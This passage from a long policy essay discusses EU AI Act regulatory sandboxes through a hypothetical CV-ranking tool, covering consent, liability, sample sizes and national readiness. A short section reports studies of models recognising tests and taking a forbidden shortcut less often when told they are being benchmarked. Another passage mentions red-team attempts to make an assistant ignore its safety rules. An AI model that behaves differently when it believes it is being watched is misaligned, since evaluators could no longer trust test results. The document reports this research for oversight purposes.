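In the hospital example, a change plan covered the update to the risk score, and the update improved the product, but it could still make the ward alarms less reliable. A plan for a single product cannot rule out such effects, so the hospital would need to test the connected systems together, and the vendors would need to warn each other about updates. According to CERRE, the Act barely addresses how companies should notify each other of such changes. Sifter should therefore negotiate a notice period with its model supplier, although a company with twelve employees may have to accept whatever the supplier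 offers.

### Retesting and returning to the sandbox

The authority could also state in the exit report when its findings stop being reliable. For Sifter, it might name the tested version and recommend a new test if the language model changes, if an employer uses the tool for a different kind of job, or after twelve months even if neither happens. A market surveillance authority that later received the report could then easily tell whether it still applied.

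The Act does not require an exit report to include such conditions, and a recommendation in a report that may stay confidential is easy to ignore. When Sifter leaves the sandbox, it could copy the conditions into its post-market monitoring plan, where they would carry more weight. Sifter must have this plan anyway, and it is part of the technical documentation that authorities can inspect.

The provider might return to the sandbox for a major change. Sifter can't bring back the version it is already selling, but its next version may qualify because EU law treats a substantially modified system as a new one. The Commission's draft sandbox rules of December 2025 would have admitted systems undergoing significant modifications, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*.

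Time is the main obstacle to returning to the sandbox. The authority may take three months to decide on an application, and Sifter has 60 days before its supplier retires the old model. Upstart gave up its legal protection to avoid a similar delay. Authorities could offer former participants a shorter procedure that repeats only the tests affected by the change, but they would need staff available at short notice. Returning makes more sense for changes a company can schedule itself, such as adding video interviews to a tool that has only read CVs.

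## Who is protected when the people harmed are not customers?

A company that tests a high-risk AI system on real people normally needs their informed consent and must be able to reverse what the system decides about them. These rules protect a patient fairly well if the patient can have an ordinary examination instead, but they give much less protection to job applicants, who may be afraid to refuse and would struggle to claim compensation if they lost the job because of a faulty ranking.

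### What a refund cannot repair

The customer in a typical FCA test has chosen the product, and the worst outcome is usually a loss of money. If a new transfer service loses a customer's £500, the firm can repay it.

A job applicant's loss is harder to establish. The first version of Sifter's tool, which penalised employment gaps, put 15 women in its top 60. If the women were as suitable as the men, there should have been about 24. If the logistics company had interviewed those 60 people and hired five, about nine women would have missed an interview because of the tool, but nobody could tell which nine.

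Each interview carried a one-in-twelve chance of a job, so the nine women together lost, on average, three-quarters of a job. If the job paid €6,000 a year more than they would otherwise earn, their expected loss was €4,500 in the first year, or less than €40 for each of the 120 women who applied. Hardly anyone would go to court over €40. Yet one woman may well have lost a job she needed, and all 120 competed on unfair terms.

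The law can also limit compensation for such a loss. The EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work generally bars member states from capping compensation for discrimination, but it allows a cap if the employer proves that an applicant's only loss was the refusal to consider her application. This is roughly what happens to someone a ranking tool filters out.

Money can't undo the harm to some of the other people whom high-risk systems assess. A benefits office can repay a claimant whom an AI system wrongly flagged for fraud, but by then she may have lost her flat. A suspect held overnight because of a false facial match can't get that time back. A patient whose melanoma the software missed may need much harsher treatment.

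### Finance harms bystanders too

Financial products can also hurt people who never chose them. Fraudsters can use a new payment app to collect money from victims who have never heard of the company behind it. A lender's model can turn away reliable borrowers, who then never become customers. If a popular product fails, the losses can spread to other firms and their customers, which is one reason the FCA keeps its tests small.

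The two fields overlap, since a company could use a financial sandbox to test a personal loan model that would be high-risk under the AI Act. Loan applicants choose the lender but not the model it uses, and Sifter's job applicants were in the same position with the employer's ranking tool.

The difference in who bears the risk is partly one of degree, but it still matters for test design. In most FCA tests, the person most at risk is the customer, who has a contract with the firm and can complain to an ombudsman. In Sifter's test, the customer is the logistics company, but the applicants bear most of the risk.

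This also weakens the commercial pressure to fix mistakes. People who dislike a savings app can delete it, but a job applicant cannot make an employer switch to another ranking tool. The employer may be happy with a tool that wrongly rejects good applicants, as long as the people it hires are good.

### Which safeguards apply in a sandbox

The main protections for people in real-world tests are in Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act. The headings of both articles refer to testing outside sandboxes, but under Article 76, market surveillance authorities must also check compliance with Article 60 when a test takes place inside one. *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (Genicot and Moraes, 2025) concludes that the consent rules in Article 61 therefore apply in both settings.

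The Digital Omnibus supports their interpretation, since the sandbox plan must now incorporate the real-world testing plan that Article 60 requires. On this reading, the safeguards for high-risk systems compare as follows:

| Safeguard | Inside a sandbox | Outside a sandbox (Article 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Required, except for some law enforcement tests | Same |
| Right to withdraw and have personal data deleted | Yes | Yes |
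| Outputs that people can reverse and disregard | Required | Required |
| Oversight by qualified people at the provider and the organisation using the system | Required | Required |
| Protection for people vulnerable because of age or disability | The authority may waive this condition | Required |
| Time limit | The authority may waive the limit | Six months, with one possible extension of six months |
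| Agreement of the authority | The authority must agree the plan | Silence for 30 days counts as approval, if national law allows |
| Data protection authority | Involved if the project uses personal data | The Act does not require its involvement |

In most respects, people are at least as well protected inside a sandbox as outside, but the waiver for vulnerable people is a strange exception. A longer test may be useful when a system needs a year of data, but close supervision does not seem to justify dropping a specific protection for disabled applicants. The authority does not have to grant the waiver, and if it did, the general sandbox rules would still require it to deal with significant risks to those applicants' rights.

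The protection is also limited to vulnerability due to age or disability, so it would not cover an applicant who is vulnerable because she is in debt or because her residence permit depends on finding work.

Products such as cars, aircraft and machinery have a separate testing regime outside sandboxes. Article 60a of the EU AI Act requires national frameworks for these tests to include most of the Article 60 safeguards, but not the rule that outputs must be reversible. That omission makes sense, because a lorry's braking cannot be undone. But protection then depends more on other safeguards, such as a trained driver who can take over.

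The authority can suspend, end or change a test after any third party reports a serious incident, so a rejected applicant or a trade union could prompt it to intervene. That would protect later applicants but would not help those the employer has already turned down.

### Can a job applicant refuse?

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 61*, Sifter has to explain the test to applicants in clear terms and get their consent before it starts. The explanation must cover their right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and how they can ask for the tool's output to be reversed or ignored.

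But an applicant who wants the job may doubt that refusing is safe. The employer might see her as difficult or suspect she has something to hide. Even if the employer would never hold a refusal against her, she can't know that. Claimants who depend on a benefits office have even more reason to agree to whatever it proposes.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that it is problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees, because they are unlikely to give it freely. Those guidelines cover consent to the use of personal data, which is legally separate from consent to take part in a test. But an applicant is under the same pressure in both cases, so Sifter shouldn't assume that a signed form shows a free choice.

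Consent works better when people lose little by refusing. A hospital could offer patients a choice between a dermatologist alone and a dermatologist assisted by AI. If the usual examination is just as quick and thorough, a patient can say no without losing anything. Doctors also have long experience of asking people to join trials. An employer could offer a similar choice by having a recruiter read the applications of everyone who refuses AI screening.

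Even this would not protect everyone affected by a ranking tool. Suppose that 240 of Sifter's 300 applicants agree and 60 refuse, and recruiters read those 60 applications by hand. If the tool ranks one of the 240 too highly, that person may take an interview place from someone who refused. The EU AI Act defines a subject of testing as a person who "participates" in it, according to the Act's *Article 60* page, so its consent rules don't cover the applicant who refused.

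An applicant can leave the test at any time and have her data deleted, but this does not undo what the company has already done with the data. For example, a recruiter who has seen her score of 38 may still remember it after the record is deleted.

Whether a decision can be reversed also depends on timing. While the vacancy is open, a recruiter can ignore the score and read the application again. Once someone else has signed a contract, the employer can't easily take the job back, and can offer the rejected applicant only an apology and perhaps the next vacancy. Reversibility is therefore a useful safeguard only if the employer gives applicants time to object before it makes an offer.

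Under Article 59 of the AI Act, a sandbox participant may reuse personal data only if this does not lead to decisions about the people concerned. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) calls this condition particularly challenging. A person whose existing data helps to train a system therefore has firmer protection against its decisions than an applicant who agrees to a live test.

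### The exception for the police

Asking for consent can ruin some police tests. A suspect who knows that software is looking for unusual bank transfers may stop making them. Where seeking consent would prevent the test, Article 60 lets law enforcement bodies go ahead without it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people concerned, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards.

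On paper, this protects a suspect better than consent protects a job applicant. The police could run the software on a case but keep the result from the investigators, much as Sifter hides its scores from recruiters in the first phase. But an applicant who consents to the second phase may be worse off because of her score.

The weakness is that the suspect doesn't know about the test, so he won't complain if an officer peeks at the result. Companies must register real-world tests in an EU database, but tests for law enforcement go into a section that the public cannot see. His protection therefore depends on the authority looking closely at what happened, and the provider and the police both have reasons to report that all went well.

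### Who pays for the damage

Article 57(12) protects sandbox participants from fines but not from claims for damages. Genicot and Moraes note that sandboxes commonly leave civil liability in place.

*Regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act* (Buocz, Pfotenhauer and Eisenberger, 2023) examines the draft Act using the example of an AI system that detects skin cancer. It finds considerable potential in the sandbox, but also finds that the proposal created liability risks for innovators and raised concerns about legality and equal treatment.

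A right to claim does little for an injured person unless a law covers the loss. Many national rules require the claimant to prove fault. Genicot and Moraes ask whether a company that followed its testing plan could still have breached its duty. If courts decide that it could not, official supervision would make the victim's claim harder. Sifter could argue that the authority had approved every step, and the applicant would have to show that Sifter was still careless.

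Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer has to pay for damage caused by a defect in its product even if it was careful. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Discrimination and purely financial losses don't trigger liability on their own.

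A patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software could therefore have a claim under the directive, while a woman whom Sifter's tool unfairly ranked low generally could not. The patient's claim might still fail if the harm happened during a test, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service. A properly conducted test doesn't count as either under the AI Act, but only for the purposes of that Act, so a court may have to decide whether it does under product liability law.

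In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Even if adopted, the directive would not have created a right to compensation for losses that national law did not already recognise.

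That leaves the applicant mainly with a claim against the employer under discrimination law. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. But the facts she needs are in the test results, and the exit report may be confidential. She could also claim under data protection law if misuse of her data harmed her.

According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the AI Act adds rights to complain to a market surveillance authority and to obtain an explanation of certain individual decisions. In 2021, European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other civil society organisations had called for affected people to have such rights, because the Commission's original proposal dealt almost entirely with companies and authorities. An explanation may help an applicant build a case, but a complaint to the authority does not get her compensation.

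### Proposals for better protection

#### Compensation without a lawsuit

Genicot and Moraes cite Buocz and colleagues, among others, for the idea of compensation schemes, which could include compulsory insurance of the kind Ahern suggests.

Ordinary liability insurance pays only when the company is legally liable, which would leave out many of Sifter's applicants. A fund could instead pay a fixed amount to everyone in a disadvantaged group. At €500 each, the 120 women in the example would receive a total of €60,000, which is more than the maximum fine Sifter would face for most breaches of the high-risk duties. If 50 sandbox projects shared the cost, each would pay €1,200.

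A fixed payment is too small for the woman who would have got the job and too large for those who had no chance. But it means nobody has to prove which nine women missed an interview, which would be impossible. The more serious objection is that companies might take less care if others share the cost. The fund could reduce this problem by making the company cover part of each payment.

An independent equality body would be a better choice than the sandbox authority to decide whether the test was discriminatory. The authority approved the test plan, so it may be reluctant to find that the plan harmed people.

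#### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, commented on the Commission's draft sandbox rules in March 2026. Its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* pointed out that a sandbox authority can suspend a test because of a risk to fundamental rights, but that the draft gave it no explicit guidance to consult the bodies that specialise in those rights. The EDPS suggested clarifying the need for such consultation. It also wanted the sandbox plan to specify which personal data the project may use and how it will protect people's rights.

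The EDPS got only part of what it asked for. The recitals of the final regulation, which Europalov reproduces, call for authorities that supervise fundamental rights to be involved "as appropriate" when a project raises issues within their remit. They leave out the reminder the EDPS had also requested that companies still need a valid legal basis for using personal data in a sandbox.

The wording may leave a gap for hiring tools, because some national equality bodies advise victims and publish research but do not supervise companies. A sandbox authority could conclude that it does not have to involve them. Companies might reasonably object that another participant would slow down a three-month test. An equality body could address this concern by commenting on the draft plan within a fixed period.

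#### Published plans

The European Commission's *Annex IX* lists the information that companies must register about real-world tests, including a summary of the testing plan. But under Article 71, the public can see this information only if the company agrees. Job applicants and organisations that might help them therefore can't easily find out which employers are testing AI on applications.

Publishing every plan in full could reveal trade secrets, and applicants could spoil the test by tailoring their CVs to the tool. But a short public notice could name the companies, the dates, the kind of decision and the safeguards without explaining how the scoring works. Sifter has to tell about 300 applicants the aims and length of its test anyway, so telling everyone would reveal little more.

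Genicot and Moraes doubt that publishing only summaries of the authorities' annual reports will allow proper public scrutiny. They also regard informed consent as good practice in any test that involves affected people, even in a simulated setting, partly because these people can give feedback on systems that will later affect them. Applicants with career breaks, for instance, might have raised the issue of employment gaps before Sifter scored anyone.

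### A safer test for the hiring tool

Under the current plan, recruiters in the second phase see the ranking while they decide whom to interview. Sifter could protect applicants better by having recruiters first read all the applications and choose 60 people without seeing any scores. The tool could then suggest up to ten more from among the applicants who consented, but it could not remove anyone the recruiters had chosen. The logistics company would hold extra interviews for the people added.

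Applicants who refused to take part would get a similar second chance without the tool, because another recruiter would read their applications and could also add people to the list. Sifter would collect the consent forms itself, so the first recruiter would not know who had refused. The employer would wait a week before making any offers, to give applicants time to ask for another look at their applications.

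The design doesn't remove every effect on outsiders, because someone the tool suggested could still do well in the interview and take the job from another candidate. The extra interviews and readings would also probably cost a few thousand euros, which the logistics company might refuse to pay.

The bigger drawback is that this version of the test never lets the tool recommend a rejection, and Sifter entered the sandbox to find out how much recruiters must do when the tool recommends one. The company could study that question separately by giving recruiters old applications with scores attached, some deliberately wrong, and counting how many errors they catch. Recruiters may be more careful in an exercise than on a busy workday, but no one would miss out on a job because of a mistake.

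## How much can a small, short test show?

A small test usually reveals common faults but often misses rare ones. Capping the number of participants protects people from a faulty system during the test, but makes a serious fault more likely to first appear after launch. The FCA faces the same trade-off, but a few hundred customers are often enough to find out whether anyone will buy a product, while it can take thousands of people to find out whether an AI system discriminates or occasionally fails badly.

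### Harms that never appear in the test

Suppose an AI system harms one person in 10,000. Each person in a test has a 99.99% chance of avoiding harm, so the chance that a test of 1,000 people harms no one is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5%. That leaves only about a 9.5% chance that the harm appears in the test. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| How often the harm occurs | Chance of at least one case among 300 people | Among 1,000 | Among 30,000 |
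|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 9.5% | 95% |

Drug safety researchers use the "rule of three" to interpret a test that found no harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of people tested, at 95% confidence. If a system harmed none of the 1,000 people in a test, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, it would harm about 3,000 people if it went on to assess a million. The rule also applies to subgroups, so if the test included 120 women and none were harmed, the rate among women could still be as high as 2.5%.

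Both calculations assume that someone would notice the harm before the test ended. A hospital may not learn for a year that its software missed a tumour, and a lender may wait even longer to find out which borrowers fail to repay.

### Comparing two groups

Sifter has to compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. It can't just count harms, because wrongly rejected applicants are hard to tell from rightly rejected ones.

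Suppose that in the long run the tool selects 20% of men and 16% of women, so the rate for women is exactly four-fifths of the rate for men. In the United States, a ratio below four-fifths can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*).

A four-point gap can easily arise by chance in a small sample. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real gap, and want an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. They call this second figure the test's *power*. A standard formula gives the number of people they need in each group:

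n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power. For rates of 20% and 16%:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1344) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 1,440

A slightly longer formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives 1,447 people in each group. Detecting a difference of two points instead of four would take about 6,000 people in each group, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

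Sifter therefore needs nearly 2,900 applicants, but each three-month phase of its test has only about 300. Reaching 2,900 at that pace would take well over two years. A single phase, with 120 women and 180 men, has about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the gap.

In the first phase, the tool put 12.5% of the women and 25% of the men in its top 60, a much larger gap that did reveal a problem. After Sifter retrained it, the rates were about 18% and 21%. Chance could easily explain the remaining difference, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 12-point disadvantage for women to a 6-point advantage. The authority could reasonably let the test continue, but it could not conclude that the tool treats men and women equally.

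### Why this matters more for AI

A payment firm can usually refund the one customer in 10,000 whose money goes missing. But diagnostic software that misses an emergency in one patient in 10,000 may leave 500 people without urgent treatment each year if hospitals use it on five million patients annually. Some financial failures, such as a bank collapse, are also rare and severe, but a small pilot of a savings app is unlikely to cause one.

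A short test can also easily miss differences in how AI systems treat small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a very small group may never provide conclusive evidence of bias, however large the gap. For example, if Sifter's tool rejects 80% of all applicants, it will reject all 13 members of an equally qualified group about 5.5% of the time by chance, so even rejecting everyone in a group of 13 or fewer doesn't reach the usual 5% significance level.

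In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a statistical test confirmed a planted gap of 15 percentage points in about 95% of runs when the group had 120 members, but in only 9% when it had five. Small groups are also a problem in medical datasets. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness checks for clinical risk models, estimates that detecting a five-point gap takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. The median group in its data had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

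Missing answers make the groups even smaller. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4 million applications screened by one vendor, pymetrics, and only about 40% of the applicants had stated their race. If 40% of Sifter's 300 applicants fill in its voluntary form, and 5% of those belong to one ethnic group, Sifter has data on six members of that group.

### One model, many employers

A recruiter with a strange dislike of career breaks affects one company's applicants. If Sifter's tool has the same fault and fifty employers use it, someone who applies to several of them will face it each time.

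The pymetrics data show something like this in practice. The company used 42 of its models for positions at more than one employer. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of applicants who applied to ten positions received a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would explain. This was partly because pymetrics judged applicants on their performance in online games and reused the results for 330 days, so even different models used the same evidence. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies, rejections by different employers were close to independent.

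Employers may not avoid the problem by choosing different suppliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. All the firms used the same job description, which probably increased the overlap.

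*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) partly defends shared models. If the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share a model. But they may be different people, and an applicant whom the model wrongly scores low has little chance of finding an employer who assesses her differently.

Sifter's sandbox test can't measure this effect because it involves one kind of job at one logistics company. It provides a sample of only one employer for judging how the tool performs at others.

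### Models that recognise a test

Some advanced models can also tell when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, for better if the description was correct and for worse if it was wrong.

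A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a more worrying change. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence added to the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The author calls the result very tentative. It does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's result, because the added sentence also revealed what the benchmark measured.

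This is a greater concern for AI agents that carry out long tasks than for a tool that scores CVs. It also affects the choice of test. A language model may recognise a batch of invented CVs as a test, whereas applications for a real vacancy look the same during the test as they will after launch.

### Testing on more data without exposing more people

With old applications, Sifter could easily reach 1,440 men and 1,440 women without putting anyone's job at risk. It could also make small changes to an application, such as adding a career break, and see whether the score falls. Because each application would be compared with its own altered copy, Sifter would need far fewer of them to find a consistent effect.

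However, combining applications for different jobs can hide discrimination. Across all pymetrics positions, the selection rate for Black applicants was about 90% of the rate for white applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions disadvantaged Black applicants under the US standard. That figure is corrected for the number of comparisons, because testing more positions produces more false alarms. Without the correction, it was 17.6%.

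Researchers have begun to predict rare failures by extrapolating from smaller test sets. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, then use the riskiest questions to predict the worst cases in a larger set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested this method on 7,725 harmful requests, many of them paraphrases of one another. Estimates from 30% of the requests reliably predicted the risk in the other 70%.

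*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applied a similar method to simulated deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test set. The method depends on future questions resembling the test questions, so it would be less reliable if Sifter tested on applications for warehouse jobs and then sold the tool to hospitals. It also requires a way to recognise harmful outputs, and instructions for building a weapon are easier to recognise as harmful than an unfair score of 38.

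### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, the system processes new cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its output. Sifter's first phase works this way. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes hospital software that assessed incoming X-rays while radiologists could not see its results.

Silent running largely removes the reason for keeping a test small. Sifter could run its tool at ten employers for a year and collect enough cases to compare men and women, though it would still need a legal basis for using the applicants' data. It would also learn how the tool performs on current applications, which it couldn't learn from old data.

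It wouldn't learn how recruiters respond to the scores, so its plan has a second phase. Similarly, *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial of software that reads tissue samples cannot directly show whether the software saves pathologists time.

Sandbox authorities also have no established medical method for silent trials to copy. A review found large differences in how researchers ran these trials and no clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

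### Enlarging the test in stages

Clinical trials start with a few people and admit more as evidence of safety accumulates. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* applies this idea to medical AI. Developers run the system silently, check for bias across subgroups and test it on deliberately difficult images before moving to the next stage.

The rule of three helps to choose the size of each step. If a test on 1,000 people causes no harm, the true rate could still be 0.3%, so the next stage could harm about 30 people if it includes 10,000, or about six if it includes 2,000. Smaller steps are safer but take longer, and the provider needs to agree in advance what result would stop the expansion.

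The FCA can enforce gradual growth through customer limits in a restricted authorisation. An AI authority could include several stages in the sandbox plan, but once Sifter has launched its tool, it can go from 300 applicants to 300,000 without needing anyone's permission.

Medicine rarely applies its own standard to AI. HealthDay (2026) reported that only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices that US regulators had authorised by December 2025 had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

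### A framework for technical testing

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan so far for technical tests in AI sandboxes. It divides a sandbox project into 29 activities, starting with the first call to a helpdesk and ending with monitoring after launch. It also lists 15 requirements for the testing environment, such as secure records and compatibility with outside testing tools.

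They distinguish *controls*, such as a risk management procedure, which the authority inspects, from *tests*, which technical experts carry out. Testing has six steps. Sifter and the experts would first decide what to examine, such as bias against women. The experts would then choose a type of test, find a recognised method, set up the environment, run the test and report the results.

The framework would make tests easier to repeat and compare, but it doesn't require anyone to calculate how many people a test needs. An authority could follow all six steps and still approve a test that has a one-in-seven chance of finding the problem. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that software can't choose the right questions or decide how much weight the results deserve.

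*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, describes software for putting these ideas into practice and a first trial of parts of it. The trial tested an Italian start-up's assistant, which helps companies assess the data protection risks of their projects. One of the two tests tried to make the assistant ignore its safety rules, and it succeeded often enough that the developers added safeguards. The assistant resisted better in a second run, and the results went into an appendix to the exit report. The paper doesn't report how many attacks succeeded before or after the change.

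The paper also recognises that a provider that influences the choice of tests has a conflict of interest, because it can make its system look good by leaving out tests the system might do badly on. The software's report lists the selected tests so that the authority can see which are missing.

The report should also state the smallest gap that each test could reliably detect, as *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends for fairness checks. For the first phase of Sifter's test, that was about 13 percentage points, roughly the size of the gap it found. When a group is too small to give a clear result, the same paper recommends treating the question as unresolved and examining how the system reaches its decisions. For example, Sifter could tell without a sample of 1,440 women that a tool that deducts points for career breaks will probably disadvantage mothers.

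## Can 27 countries' authorities do what one financial regulator did?

Some national authorities probably can, but many will struggle to do it alone. An AI sandbox needs engineers, statisticians and lawyers from several fields, and most member states were still preparing theirs in 2026. EU law now gives the authorities common rules and lets them share a sandbox, but they may still give companies different advice.

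### One regulator or several

When Laka needed to know whether its bicycle cover came under insurance or consumer finance, the FCA could answer on its own because it supervises both. The FCA also wrote many of the rules it was interpreting, had specialists in different parts of the industry, and could waive one of its own rules if that rule interfered with a test.

Sifter, the hypothetical company whose tool ranks job applicants, would deal with at least two authorities, one for AI and one for data protection, and perhaps an equality body. A company with an AI medical device would also deal with the medical devices regulator and, before launch, probably a notified body.

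These authorities may give conflicting advice. Suppose the AI authority tells Sifter to keep the 300 applications from its test for checking future versions of the tool. The data protection authority may want Sifter to delete them when the test ends. Neither can overrule the other, so Sifter needs them to agree before the test starts. Law professor Deirdre Ahern notes in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that regulators have also found this kind of cooperation difficult in financial sandboxes.

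Protection from fines under other laws, such as data protection law, is also less certain when several authorities are involved. In the report for FARI, Genicot doubts that the AI Act can always limit authorities' powers under other laws, and suggests that legislators would have to amend those laws to make the protection effective. Until then, Sifter would be wise to get each authority's position in writing.

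None of these authorities can waive the AI Act's requirements during a test. Financial sandboxes in the EU have a similar limit. The EU's financial supervisors, quoted by PwC Legal, say that sandboxes do not remove requirements that come from EU law. The FCA faced the same restriction in 2015.

The bigger difference is that a firm can rely less on an AI authority's interpretation of the law. The FCA could tell a firm what an FCA rule meant and promise not to act against the firm. An AI authority has to explain a law that the Commission, the standards bodies and the authorities of 26 other countries are also interpreting, and the courts may later disagree with all of them.

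### Finding the experts

To supervise a test of a hiring system, an authority needs someone who can see that 300 job applicants are too few for a reliable comparison of men and women, and a lawyer who knows how large a gap discrimination law allows. Both have to understand something about recruitment. The next company to apply to the sandbox may supply hospitals, and the staff would then need to understand health care.

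Ahern argues that companies will lose trust in a sandbox if its staff can't understand the AI systems they are testing. She expects an authority's reputation for expertise to influence how many companies apply. Member states have to fund their own authorities, and Marcelin warns that some authorities could end up with far more resources than others.

The range of subjects also makes it harder for officials to learn on the job. An FCA official who has supervised five payment firms will probably recognise the sixth firm's problem, but Spain's officials saw at most two systems from any one area.

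Countries could deal with this by specialising. The recitals of the Commission's Implementing Regulation, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), allow additional sandboxes for particular sectors, which several countries can run together. If Finland concentrated on hiring tools and Portugal on medical AI, each would gain experience faster. But Finnish officials would still know little about Portuguese employment law, so a company planning to sell hiring tools in Portugal would also need advice from Portugal.

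### How ready are the member states?

Ahern gathered public information on every country's preparations as of June 2025. One member state had a sandbox running, five were building one, four had announced their intentions, and sixteen had published no detailed plans. The total is 26 because her categories leave out Greece. The table shows the ten countries that had made the most visible progress.

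| Country | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Spain | Sandbox open, with 12 systems selected |
| Lithuania | Amended rules; the innovation agency and the communications regulator among the bodies due to run the sandbox |
| Latvia | Enabling law in place; sandbox planned under a national AI centre |
| Poland | Revised draft law after a public consultation |
| Finland | Draft law; the transport and communications agency due to run the sandbox |
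| Croatia | Law in preparation |
| Hungary | Plan for a single AI office with its own sandbox |
| Luxembourg | Commitment to legislate; plan for a single point of contact |
| Netherlands | Plans for a sandbox |
| Czech Republic | Plans for a sandbox, with the national standards agency in charge of creating it |

A country that has published no plan may still have experience. Germany was among the sixteen, yet its network regulator and partners completed a pilot project. France and Denmark have data protection sandboxes that deal with AI, and Malta has run a sandbox for checking technology since 2022. Ahern thinks Malta could adapt this scheme for the AI Act.

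Experience with financial sandboxes may have helped the early movers. According to Ahern's lists, eight of the ten countries in the table already had a financial sandbox, compared with eight to ten of the other sixteen. The second figure is a range because her lists are inconsistent about Estonia and Sweden. With so few countries, the difference could easily be due to chance.

National authorities may also have less experience with sandboxes than it seems. Ahern counts financial sandboxes in 19 member states. *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026), which separates supervised live testing from advice programmes and similar schemes, finds only eleven in the 30 countries of the European Economic Area, which includes the EU. The distinction matters because an authority that has only advised fintech companies has not yet had to decide when to stop a test.

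Only one member state had a working sandbox when Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Ahern had counted the same number almost a year earlier. The sandbox was presumably Spain's, and Spain's first round ended in June.

The EU's own timetable is partly to blame. The Commission adopted the detailed rules on 10 November 2026, three months after the original deadline for opening the sandboxes and less than nine months before the new one. Finland had expected its national rules to be in force by February 2026. Countries that tried to meet the original deadline had to design their sandboxes without knowing the common rules, and Ahern warned that they might later have to undo some of that work.

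If all 27 countries ran a programme like Spain's €4.3 million one, together they would spend roughly €116 million and supervise 324 systems. Later sandboxes may be cheaper because they can reuse Spain's guides. But costs will not shrink in proportion to a country's size, because even Malta's authority, serving about 1% of Spain's population, needs someone who understands medical AI.

### Would companies choose the most lenient country?

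Ahern and Marcelin both warn that providers may pick the least demanding sandbox, known as forum shopping. The rules seem to allow this. Under the recitals published on Europalov, any provider within the Act's scope should be able to apply, and a small company gets priority if it has an office or branch anywhere in the EU.

Suppose Sifter's own authority requires monthly reports and a second phase with real recruiters, while another country's authority accepts a short test on old applications and writes a favourable exit report, which counts throughout the EU.

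Sifter would still gain little from going abroad, since its home authority could examine the tool and order changes regardless of the report. Because the sandbox doesn't end in a licence, a lenient one can do only limited damage.

The people in the test would have more to lose, because local job applicants would bear the risk if the lenient authority allowed a live test with weak safeguards. Stricter countries might also relax their conditions if companies kept avoiding them. Australia relaxed the conditions of its financial exemption when few firms used it.

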